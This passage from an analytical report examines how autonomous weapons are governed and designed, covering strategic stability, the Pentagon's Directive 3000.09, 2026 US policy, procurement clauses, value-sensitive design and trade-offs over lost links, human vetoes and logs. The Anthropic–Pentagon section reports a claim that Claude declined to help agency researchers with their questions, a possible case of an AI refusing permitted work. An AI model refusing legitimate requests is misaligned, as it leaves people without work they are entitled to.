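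Evidence from the war therefore strongly supports letting a drone finish an attack that a person has chosen, but gives much weaker support for letting the drone choose. That could change if jamming improves, and a designer might reasonably prepare for it, but the need has not yet been shown.

### Weapons that could start a war

An army that considers only its own military needs may build weapons that leave everyone less safe, including itself. Strategic stability is the principle that weapons should not set off an arms race, escalate a conflict by accident, or encourage either side to strike first in a crisis.

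Altmann and Sauer (2017) made the best-known case for applying this principle to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They expect the weapons to spread quickly, because much of the technology is civilian and software is easy to copy, and they expect each government to fear falling behind. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports a similar fear in the United States, where some senior leaders have argued that the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

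Their second concern is a crisis in which two swarms face each other at close range. Each side would lose much of its force if it waited for the other to fire first, so both have reason to let their weapons respond within seconds. If one system misclassified a glint of sunlight as a launch, the two sides could be exchanging fire before any officer understood what was happening. Engineers could not test for this properly because rivals don't share their software.

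Even rare errors are dangerous in a long standoff. Suppose each side has 100 weapons in the area and each weapon wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 hours. Across all 200 weapons, a false alarm will occur about once every 50 hours, and the chance of at least one in a week is 97%. The consequences depend on what the designers allow a weapon to do when it detects an attack.

Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to "flash crashes" in financial markets, where trading programs react to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in less than an hour. A five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. Armies have no common exchange that can pause both sides, so each would have to build its own pause mechanism.

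RAND, an American research institute, explored similar risks in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game was set during a future confrontation in East Asia in which the United States, China and other countries had widely adopted AI and autonomous systems. Human players made each side's decisions, including how much autonomy to give their forces.

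The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, much as a government might move troops towards a border. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They also found that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because a government that risks its own soldiers looks more committed.

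A wargame can show that a chain of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. The players were not national leaders and the weapons were imaginary. What makes the result useful is that it agrees with Altmann and Sauer's argument about speed, and that designers can act on it cheaply:

- *Recall.* Commanders should be able to call back every weapon at once. Before fighting has begun, a weapon that loses its link should withdraw or end its mission. An enemy could exploit this by jamming, but in a standoff losing a patrol is better than starting a war.
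- *Pauses.* After a set number of engagements, or an encounter that its designers did not expect, the weapon should hold its fire until a person has looked at what happened.
- *Limits on automatic retaliation.* A weapon may intercept an incoming missile, but it should not automatically attack the ship or base that seems to have launched it. A false alarm then wastes an interceptor and kills nobody on the other side.
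- *Protection against capture.* Permission to operate should expire, so that a captured weapon soon becomes useless. This won't stop a rival from copying the idea.

If an army keeps the armoured-vehicle weapon circling near a tense border, any strike could start a war, so the army should require a person to approve each strike until the government has decided to fight.

Some officers will object that a rival may not build in pauses, and that the slower side will lose. This is a serious objection to pausing a ship's missile defence during an attack, but a weaker one to limiting retaliation. An accidental spiral of retaliation needs automatic responses from both sides, so one side can stop it by waiting for a human decision, even if its rival's weapons never pause.

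### How Directive 3000.09 works

The United States tries to reconcile military need with caution through the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. When the current version appeared in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official whose office handled it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A former member of that office wrote in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had believed it did. The directive mainly sets design requirements and a review process that some weapons must pass twice.

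The design requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must allow for appropriate human judgment and include suitable protection against tampering and hacking. Relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources. The operator's controls must show the system's status and make clear what the system will do and what the operator has to do. They must also give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

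Most autonomous weapons need approval from three Pentagon officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, there is a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second, they look for evidence from tests and check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

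Whether a version of the armoured-vehicle weapon must pass through the gate depends on its job.

| Version | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| It searches an area and strikes without approval | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| It can strike only a vehicle that an operator has selected, and has no mode intended for autonomous use | No |
| The army converts it to protect a staffed base from sudden mass drone attacks, and an operator can stop it | No, if it targets only equipment |
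| After approval for tanks in a desert, it receives a profile for lorries in farmland | Yes, again, if the change takes it outside the original approval |

The other exemptions cover supervised weapons that target equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the field, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not cover mines.

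Just Security has pointed out that the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends to use them, so policy alone can exempt a weapon that could operate autonomously. Officials are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders may not use or modify it outside the exemption without specific approval. These precautions are sensible but rely on commanders asking for permission in the middle of a war. A weapon that physically lacks an autonomous mode would remove that reliance.

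The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. As worded, the waiver covers only the review and its approval criteria, so the separate duties to test the weapon, examine its legality and allow for human judgment remain. This is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, though it removes a check by the officials best placed to notice if an armed service is rushing those duties.

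Military need also shapes how the directive treats failure. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which the Department of Defense defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The department adds that designers need not achieve the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never engages a target. This is reasonable, since such a weapon would be useless, but the directive leaves reviewers to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

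### American policy in 2026

The revised targeting doctrine guides how forces choose targets. It doesn't authorise them to build autonomous weapons, because the directive governs what they may develop and field. The new chapter on future targeting acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas", calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines and tells the military to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. But it doesn't supply those guidelines, and the Pentagon approved it without announcing it. Suppliers would probably take it as a sign of what the Pentagon may want to buy next.

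The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, required an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. As of early December, no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Contractors who can see only the 2023 text would be wise to design to it and keep records that would satisfy a stricter version.

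The update could increase or reduce scrutiny. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate drone delivers the explosive. This would bring more systems under scrutiny and prevent companies from avoiding it by moving target selection from the munition to a server and describing the munition as simple. But a definition that included ordinary planning software would overwhelm the reviewers.

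Pressure for speed is also growing. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He argued that Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than for one type of drone. Under what he calls "warfighting acquisition", operators would work directly with entrepreneurs, and decisions and money would move closer to frontline units.

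The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A memorandum of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new unified command. The memorandum adds that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

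Fast software updates will conflict with careful review. If a frontline unit and a start-up retrain the armoured-vehicle weapon every week, some of those changes will probably take it outside what senior officials approved. The Pentagon could review every such change, which would greatly slow the updates, or quietly stop treating them as substantial. It would be better to approve in advance the kinds of change that need only automated retesting, such as a new map, and send any new target type or terrain back to the senior officials.

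Hegseth's September counter-drone memorandum shows how procedures can give officials a strong incentive to approve requests. According to ExecutiveGov, it requires a signed explanation for any rejected request, and an approver who takes more than 30 days to respond triggers a notice to the secretary's front office. This may well save lives when the requests are for systems that intercept drones. If the Pentagon applied the same approach to weapons that attack crewed vehicles, it should also require officials to sign their reasons for approval.

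Unlike the American directive, Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out some weapons. It opposes those that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle. But that involvement can consist of setting the weapon's operating limits in advance, so the policy would not necessarily exclude the armoured-vehicle weapon. Britain has also declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, although a House of Lords committee urged it to do so in 2023. An American designer can work out fairly precisely whether a weapon needs senior review, while a British designer has less guidance on which weapons the policy prohibits.

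These differences matter when allies buy the same weapon. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. A supplier could build to the strictest of them or sell each army a different configuration. Selling different configurations is more attractive commercially, but if they differ only in a software setting, the safeguard depends on controlling who can change that setting.

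### From a principle to a contract

Companies build what contracts pay for. A 2026 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), co-written by Netta Goussac and presented in Geneva in March, examines procurement. According to the summary on UNODA's meeting page, procurement is when officials specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance, the work of building justified confidence in a system. States are already changing their procurement rules to get military AI faster, and SIPRI argues that they should use the same reforms to put their legal duties and policy commitments into effect.

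That is good advice, provided that officials settle the details that a principle such as "governable" leaves open. With invented figures, a useful contract for the armoured-vehicle weapon might proceed as follows:

1. *Requirement.* The weapon breaks off within two seconds of an abort command, at any distance up to 15 kilometres.
2. *Evidence.* The supplier sends 3,000 commands on a workbench and 300 in flight, including some under jamming, while army testers watch. The contract sets a maximum number of failures for each condition.
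3. *Payment.* The army withholds a large share of the price until the weapon passes.
4. *Changes.* The supplier may not alter the software without the army's consent, and repeats the relevant tests after each change.
5. *Access.* The army receives the logs in a form that it can read without the supplier's help, and may show them to outside investigators.

The last two items are easy to forget and hard to obtain later. If the supplier owns the data format and its weapon hits a tractor by mistake, the army may have to ask the supplier what the software did. The contract can protect legitimate trade secrets, such as source code, while still giving investigators the sensor readings, settings and commands.

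Contracts can also reward the wrong things. Ukraine has let units earn points for video-confirmed hits and exchange them for new drones, so the government and its suppliers quickly learn what works against Russian forces. They would learn little about mistaken strikes on tractors from the same scheme, because no unit earns points for reporting a mistake. An army that paid for the armoured-vehicle weapon by the number of tanks destroyed should deduct for wrongful strikes, and pay someone other than the supplier or the crew to look for them.

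An army can buy weapons quickly without being careless if it keeps a standard set of clauses on abort commands, logs and updates, and attaches it to every purchase from a small drone to a missile. It would negotiate those points once instead of omitting them whenever it is in a hurry.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can set their own conditions in negotiations. In 2026 this led to a lawsuit between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models the department had used on classified networks, including for operations in Iran. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Talks broke down in February. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company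 a supply chain risk, which bars it from the department's contracts and bars contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that people should make the final decision to use force. It did not object to military work in general. In court, it also argued that the government was punishing it for its views, misusing a national security law, and bypassing the normal process for cancelling contracts.

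The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to withhold lawful functions from the armed forces. As evidence, it cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with their questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms of use. The department warned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an active operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

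Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges therefore did not need to find that the company meant harm, and they saw no reason to doubt its good intentions.

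In the case reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They wrote that the Pentagon had announced its decision before supplying the reasons, and that companies could not keep safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked might get them blacklisted.

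*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court not to rehear the case, arguing that it raises no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Until it does, the Pentagon's exclusion stands.

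Both rulings concern the government's powers over its suppliers. They do not decide whether armies should use AI models in autonomous weapons, or whether Claude would be reliable enough.

### Should suppliers set limits?

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they often know most about how their products fail. If the firm that wrote the armoured-vehicle weapon's recognition software knows that the software performs badly in snow, it should warn the army. It would also be responsible to decline to sell the software for winter use, and the firm may share the blame if it sells it anyway.

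The best argument against letting suppliers restrict how their products are used is that companies have no democratic authority over how a country defends itself. An elected government answers to voters and courts for its wars, at least in principle, while a chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors. If every supplier added its own rules, an army's map software, recognition software and radio could each be barred from different missions. A company could also impose limits that most people would find foolish, such as refusing to help an ally it disliked.

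These arguments apply more strongly to some limits than to others. If a company declines a contract, the army can look for another supplier. A restriction in a signed contract also causes few problems, because officials can read it before they depend on the product. The danger is greatest when a supplier can change what a fielded weapon does, or when the product refuses tasks in ways its buyers could not predict, because a crew may then discover the restriction during an attack, when it has the same effect as a fault in the weapon.

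The June memorandum addresses this danger. Carahsoft, a technology reseller, summarises one provision as a guarantee that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. This is sound engineering, since an unannounced change can invalidate the system's tests. But the memorandum also orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). If officials apply this broadly, a supplier might hesitate to disclose that its software is unsafe for a particular use, in case the warning looks like a restriction.

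Officials could avoid that by separating a supplier's technical warnings from its policy conditions. A warning such as "This software wrongly matches one tractor in 20 in fog" is information about the product, and the contract should require the supplier to provide it. A statement such as "We will not permit its use without human approval" is a condition, which the government may accept, negotiate or reject. The two can overlap, as they do in Anthropic's argument, which combines a claim about reliability with a view about who should decide to use force. The government can test the reliability claim, and it is entitled to disagree about who should decide.

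A built-in refusal is acceptable when the army has asked for it, tested it and trained crews to expect it. The refusal-only check that Galliott and Scholz proposed, for instance, would make a weapon abort a strike its crew had ordered if it detected a red cross. A supplier that wants a similar limit should propose it openly before the sale, and the army should be able to verify that the product contains no other limits.

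Limits set by a supplier, even well-designed ones, are a weak substitute for public rules. If one company refuses to let its software select targets without approval, an army can hire a competitor or write its own software, and civilians are no safer. A government that thinks a person should approve every strike on a crewed vehicle can put that requirement in its own directive and in every contract, which would bind all its suppliers.

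## How would the same weapon differ under each principle?

A government that writes its own requirements still has to turn a principle such as dignity or least harm into something a supplier can build and a tester can check. Value-sensitive design is a method for doing this. Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing it for computer systems in the 1980s, and it has since spread to other fields, such as energy. Its users assume that every technology favours some values over others, and they argue that designers should therefore choose those values early and on purpose.

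### From a value to a requirement

*Translating Values into Design Requirements* (Van de Poel, 2013) proposes the value hierarchy, a tool with three levels. The top level is a value, something people have moral reason to pursue. The middle level contains norms, which state what pursuing the value means in a particular setting. The bottom level contains requirements specific enough to check. According to Delft Design for Values (2018), one of Van de Poel's examples is a chicken farm, where animal welfare might lead to a norm that hens have room to move, and then to a minimum floor area per hen.

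For the armoured-vehicle weapon, the value might be protecting civilians. A norm could be that the weapon strikes only while the launching officer's information about the area is fresh, and a requirement could be that each mission ends within 20 minutes. Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what a requirement is for. If the supplier wants 40 minutes, the norm gives the army grounds to ask for evidence that the officer's information stays fresh for that long.

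People can reasonably disagree at every step from a principle to a design. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) gives the example of a health app that should protect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control over one's own data, the app must let users choose who receives what. "Human control" is just as ambiguous, since it could require a radio link to the weapon or only a careful decision before launch.

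### Umbrello's proposals

Umbrello (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, would take the values for autonomous weapons from the laws of war and rules of engagement, because theories of ethics are much harder to program. He opposes a ban, which he expects would drive research to places where nobody could govern or monitor it. His approach is practical because armies already have to follow both sets of rules. But he treats rules of engagement as international, when governments and coalitions write their own. Some are also classified, as Firlej and Taeihagh point out, so a supplier could build a weapon that faithfully follows rules the public has never seen.

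*Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (Umbrello, 2021) separates values that a design should promote from values that it must respect. Designers turn the first kind into criteria, which they satisfy as fully as they can, and the second into constraints, which every acceptable design has to meet. Umbrello places distinction and proportionality among the values to promote, and preventing harm and making the system explicable among those to respect. In one branch of his hierarchy of values, norms and requirements, distinction leads through preventing harm to a norm of fielding the system in stages, which leads to requirements for adversarial testing and for monitoring changes in the data the system encounters.

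This classification seems partly backwards. The ban on directing attacks at civilians is clearly a constraint, and it would be odd to satisfy it "as much as possible". Other legal duties, such as taking feasible precautions, are matters of degree. A designer would do better to split the law between the two groups.

Umbrello also lets the context determine which values come first. He suggests that designers of an aerial weapon might not need to make distinction a technical priority, because officers deal with it in the briefing before the mission. That could work if the officers know that only enemy tanks are in the area, but not over farmland, where they can't know in advance whether an object the sensor detects will be a tractor.

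Another problem is deciding whose values count. Van de Poel distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect ones, whose lives it affects. The operator is a direct stakeholder and the farmer an indirect one, but Umbrello's 2019 proposal draws primarily on military stakeholders. *Value Sensitive Design for autonomous weapon systems* (2023) identifies public debate as an opportunity for the method and the secrecy of weapons design as a threat to it. The farmer may live in the enemy's country and will never attend a design workshop. The army could at least appoint someone to argue the farmer's case, though it would still employ that person.

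### What Dutch defence staff and civilians thought

Surveys are another way to find out which values matter to people. Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, surveyed 239 people at the Dutch defence ministry, 149 of them military. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reported those results alongside a survey of 294 civilians recruited online.

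All respondents read about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul. In every version of the story, the drone attacked an approaching vehicle, killing four people who appeared to have large weapons and five children playing near the road. Some respondents read that a human operated the drone, and others read that it was autonomous. In one of the two autonomous versions, the drone also weighed the pros and cons before attacking. Respondents then rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

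| Statement | Defence staff, human-operated | Defence staff, autonomous | Civilians, human-operated | Civilians, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29 | 31 |
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

Both groups worried more about the autonomous drone than the human-operated one. According to the 2019 paper's summary, both also thought it showed less respect for dignity, but the scores support this only for the defence staff. The groups also differed on blame, but the statement about blame was ambiguous because someone who blames a human-operated drone may mean its operator.

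The dignity result is the most interesting for design. Defence staff scored the versions differently, which suggests they cared about more than who died. An army that designed weapons only to minimise harm would miss something that many of its own people seem to value. But the difference is only about 10 points, and even the human-operated drone scored poorly.

The samples were also weak. About 40 military personnel passed the defence survey on to colleagues, so the respondents were not a random selection. Verdiesen found that the basic autonomous version had 32 more respondents than the human-operated one, perhaps because people who expected a survey about autonomous weapons dropped out when they got the human-operated version. Verdiesen and colleagues call their work exploratory and concede that anxiety is an emotion, not a moral value. Even a perfect survey would show only what people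 value, and designers would still have to ask whether there are good reasons for valuing it.

### Six specifications for one weapon

Suppose six teams receive the same airframe, sensors and recognition software, and each follows a single principle. The table gives one reasonable specification for each. All six teams must obey the law, and the first team, which follows "legal compliance alone", adds no further requirements. The dignity column follows Asaro's view that a person must decide on each killing. Under the ICRC's narrower proposal, the weapon could strike a crewed tank without approval.

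| | Legal compliance alone | Meaningful human control | Least harm | Dignity | Military effectiveness | Strategic stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target type** | Any military objective that the weapon can lawfully pick out | Vehicles whose selection crews can predict | Any lawful target that other weapons would stop at greater cost to civilians | Crewed vehicles only with approval, uncrewed ones without | Every lawful target that matters to the battle | Vehicles that have crossed the border, never bases or launchers beyond it |
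| **Operating limits** | As tight as lawful use requires in that place | Small and short enough for one officer to judge in advance | Set by civilian traffic, with a cap on total wrongful strikes | No unapproved strike where people may be aboard or nearby | Wide, and adjustable by the commander | A buffer along the border, and a pause after a few engagements |
| **Human role** | Assesses legality before launch and suspends an attack that appears unlawful | Understands the weapon, watches it and can stop it | Whichever role causes least harm in trials | Considers and approves every strike that could kill | As few operators as possible | The government authorises use, and commanders can recall every weapon |
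| **Behaviour on lost link** | Continues only if its limits still keep strikes lawful | Ends the mission, unless an officer has approved that area for unsupervised use | Whichever response should harm fewer people there | Strikes no crewed vehicle that a person has not already approved | Continues | Withdraws or ends the mission if fighting has not begun |
| **Evidence needed before fielding** | A weapons review, with error rates for the intended places | Crews predict its choices and stop it in time | Trials against the army's other options | Nobody can bypass the approval step, and operators have time to think | Results under jamming and deception | False-alarm rates when many weapons and a simulated rival interact |
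| **Records** | Enough to investigate a possible violation | Settings, screens and commands, with names | The result of every strike | Who approved each strike, and what they saw | What worked and what failed | A timed log that could help show a rival that a strike was accidental |

The legal column is the least definite because nearly every entry depends on where the army uses the weapon. A supplier working from that column alone would have to ask the army for more information.

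The dignity principle has the firmest requirements for the human role but implies little about how accurately the weapon must recognize targets. A weapon that proposed ten tractors as targets for every tank could satisfy the principle if a person thought carefully about each proposal. Few people who care about dignity would want that weapon, which suggests that they also rely on another principle, such as least harm.

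The least-harm team might remove the operator if trials showed that operators increased harm. It might also conclude that the army shouldn't field the weapon at all, because a remotely piloted drone does less harm. The stability team's specification would depend on when the weapon is used, because the same strike could be routine in the second month of a war but disastrous the day before it starts.

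### What the six designs share

Van de Poel borrows from the philosopher John Rawls the idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Stakeholders can accept the same design requirements while ranking the underlying values differently. The military-effectiveness team has the most reason to resist safeguards, so a good test of a shared requirement is whether that team would want it too. At least five requirements pass:

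- *An abort command that works.* The army's own troops may move into the area after launch.
- *Boundaries on area and time.* A weapon that strays or stays up too long endangers friendly forces, and the army has to know where it can safely send people.
- *Realistic tests of recognition.* A weapon that wastes itself on tractors doesn't stop tanks.
- *Protection against tampering, and no unapproved changes to the software.* A commander can't plan around a weapon that an enemy has altered or that no longer behaves as it did in trials.
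- *A record of settings and results.* Engineers need it to find out why a mission failed.

An army could write these five requirements into a contract without first settling any philosophical dispute. The teams agree on the requirements but would set different figures for them. The effectiveness team might accept an abort command that works 95% of the time, while the stability team would want a much higher figure near a tense border. People who want to ban these weapons could support all five requirements and still think no list of safeguards makes such a weapon acceptable.

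Value-sensitive design calls the opposite case a "value dam," a feature that some stakeholders oppose so strongly that designers should leave it out. For the dignity team, the ability to strike a crewed vehicle without approval is a value dam. If the army respects every dam, that team in effect decides for everyone, so someone must still decide whose objections are good enough.

### When the link fails

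The six teams disagree most sharply about what a weapon should do when it loses its communication link. Suppose the enemy jams an army's 100 weapons, each over a stretch of farmland with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, as in the earlier example. If each weapon continues and strikes the first vehicle it identifies as a target, together they hit about 69 armoured vehicles and 31 civilian ones. If they abort, they hit nothing, and the army may lose the bridge it is defending.

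If the army has already cleared the areas until only 5 civilian vehicles remain in each, the same weapons would hit about 99 armoured vehicles and 1 civilian one. Aborting would still protect civilians, but the army would give up many more hits on armoured vehicles for each civilian vehicle spared.

Two of Van de Poel's strategies for handling conflicts between values could help here. Designers can respecify a value by finding another adequate version of the requirement that doesn't cause the conflict. For example, before launch, an officer could approve a smaller area in which the weapon may act unsupervised. Designers can also look for a new design that avoids the problem. The weapon could finish a strike on a vehicle that a person had already approved, and otherwise hold its fire for a few minutes in case the link returned.

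These changes leave a smaller but harder conflict. Sometimes the weapon will find its tank only after the link has failed, in a place the officer wasn't sure about. The army then has to decide whether to accept the risk to civilians or let the tank go.

### When the veto makes decisions worse

Now suppose the link works, and the weapon sends a supervisor 100 requests to strike, 95 of them correct. She rejects 19 of the correct requests and 2 of the 5 mistaken ones. Her veto reduces the number of right decisions from the 95 the weapon would have made alone to 78, so by that measure she has lowered its accuracy considerably.

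Yet wrongful strikes have fallen from 5 to 3. A veto can only remove strikes, so it never directly adds a wrongful one. Its main drawback is that the army stops 76 tanks instead of 95 and may launch more weapons to make up the difference. Stopping 95 tanks would take 125 requests and lead to about 3.8 wrongful strikes, still fewer than 5.

A worse supervisor would change the answer. If she rejected 20% of the correct requests but only 10% of the mistaken ones, stopping 95 tanks would lead to about 5.6 wrongful strikes, more than with no veto at all. In general, if c is the share of correct requests that she rejects and w the share of mistaken ones, then

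wrongful strikes per tank stopped = (5 ÷ 95) × (1 − w) ÷ (1 − c)

The veto therefore reduces harm per tank only if w is larger than c, meaning she rejects mistaken requests at a higher rate than correct ones. An army can measure both rates in simulated missions. The formula leaves out delay, which could make a strike more dangerous if the tank reaches a village while she is deciding.

If a supervisor rejects good requests more often than bad ones, the least-harm team would remove that supervisor's veto. The dignity team would keep a human decision even if some people died as a result, which is the hardest part of its position to defend. The human-control team would probably say that the supervisor isn't exercising meaningful control, and would fix the display or the training first.

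The supervisor is most valuable when she has information the machine lacks, such as the news that the bridge is gone. If she only re-examines the image the software has already classified, she may well classify it less accurately. Designers should therefore give her different information, and measure w and c again before anyone proposes removing her.

### When the enemy could capture the records

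Investigators want a detailed log, but the enemy may recover it if the weapon crashes without exploding. Captured records could reveal where the crew was, which officers approved the mission and what the software mistakes for a tank. An army may reasonably fear that the enemy will use them to disguise its tanks.

The army could have the weapon erase all its data when it crashes. That would protect secrets, but it would also destroy evidence when the crash itself needed investigating. A unit could also use the feature to hide what it had done.

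A better design divides the information by where the army needs it:

1. The names stay at headquarters, and the weapon carries only a mission number.
2. The crew's settings and approvals stay at the launcher, with a copy elsewhere in case the enemy destroys it.
3. The weapon encrypts its sensor readings with a key that can lock the log but not open it. The key that opens it never leaves headquarters.
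4. An inspector outside the chain of command also holds a key, so that the unit under investigation can't withhold the log.

This removes most of the conflict, with modest drawbacks. The enemy could still examine a captured weapon's recognition software, because the weapon cannot work without it. But that is also true of a weapon that keeps no records, so the danger of capture is a weaker argument against logs than it first appears. It is a better argument for protecting the software, and for changing and retesting it after a weapon goes missing.

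Secrecy remains a problem after the war because the stability team wants a log that a government can show to a rival, and relatives of the dead may want to see it too. The army could agree in advance to release the time, place and result of each strike, but withhold the readings that expose weaknesses in the software.

### Three rules for settling conflicts

Design can't resolve every conflict between the principles, so an army needs a rule for settling the rest. One option is a *fixed order of priority*, in which a lower principle counts only when the higher ones don't decide the matter. Suppose the order is law, then human control, then military effectiveness. A weapon that loses its communications link then aborts any strike that a person hasn't already approved. If the army ranks effectiveness above human control instead, the weapon continues wherever the law allows.

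A fixed ranking of the principles is easy to test, and officers can't change it under pressure. Putting the law first also makes sense, because an army may not trade legality for anything else. But the ranking gives strange results among the lower principles. If human control always outranks effectiveness, the weapon must abort over an empty strip of ground even when the bridge is about to fall and supervision would add very little.

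Another option is to set *minimum thresholds and then make trade-offs*. Van de Poel calls the first part satisficing, which means looking for a design that is good enough on every value instead of the best on one. For the lost link, the army might let the weapon continue only if all of these hold:

- Fighting has already begun.
- The target profile covers only tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles.
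- An officer has approved unsupervised flight in that area, for at most 10 minutes.
- No more than 2% of matches are likely to be wrong, on the worst plausible estimate of civilian traffic.

With 10 armoured vehicles in the area, the last threshold allows at most 9 civilian vehicles. The farmland fails by a wide margin because 31% of matches there are wrong, while the cleared area passes with about 1% wrong. Once a mission meets every threshold, the army can weigh the remaining trade-offs, such as whether stopping one more tank is worth losing the chance to recover the weapon.

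The drawback is that somebody has to choose the figures, and 2% has no special moral standing. A mission at 2.1% would fail even if it were very important. People who care about dignity would add another threshold, that no unapproved strike may hit a crewed vehicle. The weapon would then let every newly found tank go, so thresholds make the disagreement easier to see but don't remove it.

The last option is *case-by-case judgement by commanders*, which resembles Umbrello's view that context should determine the priorities. A captain who knows the valley may see that a written threshold makes no sense that day, and one named person is then accountable for the choice. But she can't intervene once the link to the weapon is lost, so she has to choose "continue" or "abort" for that case before launch, without knowing what the weapon will find. She may also have to choose while losing a battle,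 when "continue" is most tempting.

| Rule | Farmland, war under way | Cleared area, war under way | Border in a crisis, before any fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, with human control above effectiveness | Abort | Abort | Abort |
| Thresholds, then trade-offs | Abort | Continue for up to 10 minutes | Abort |
| Commander's judgement | Depends on the captain and how badly the battle is going | Probably continue | Depends on a captain who may not know what her government intends |

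Thresholds seem the best of the three principles for when the weapon loses its communications link. They rightly treat the farmland and the cleared area differently, and they don't leave a captain to decide whether to risk starting a war. Still, no threshold should permit a strike that international humanitarian law forbids.

Commanders' judgement can still be useful within the thresholds if it can only stop an attack. A captain who sees refugees approaching should be able to abort even though every condition holds, but she should not be able to make the weapon continue when one fails. If the army finds that the thresholds are making it lose battles with little benefit to civilians, the people who set them can change them openly, with new evidence, before the next launch.
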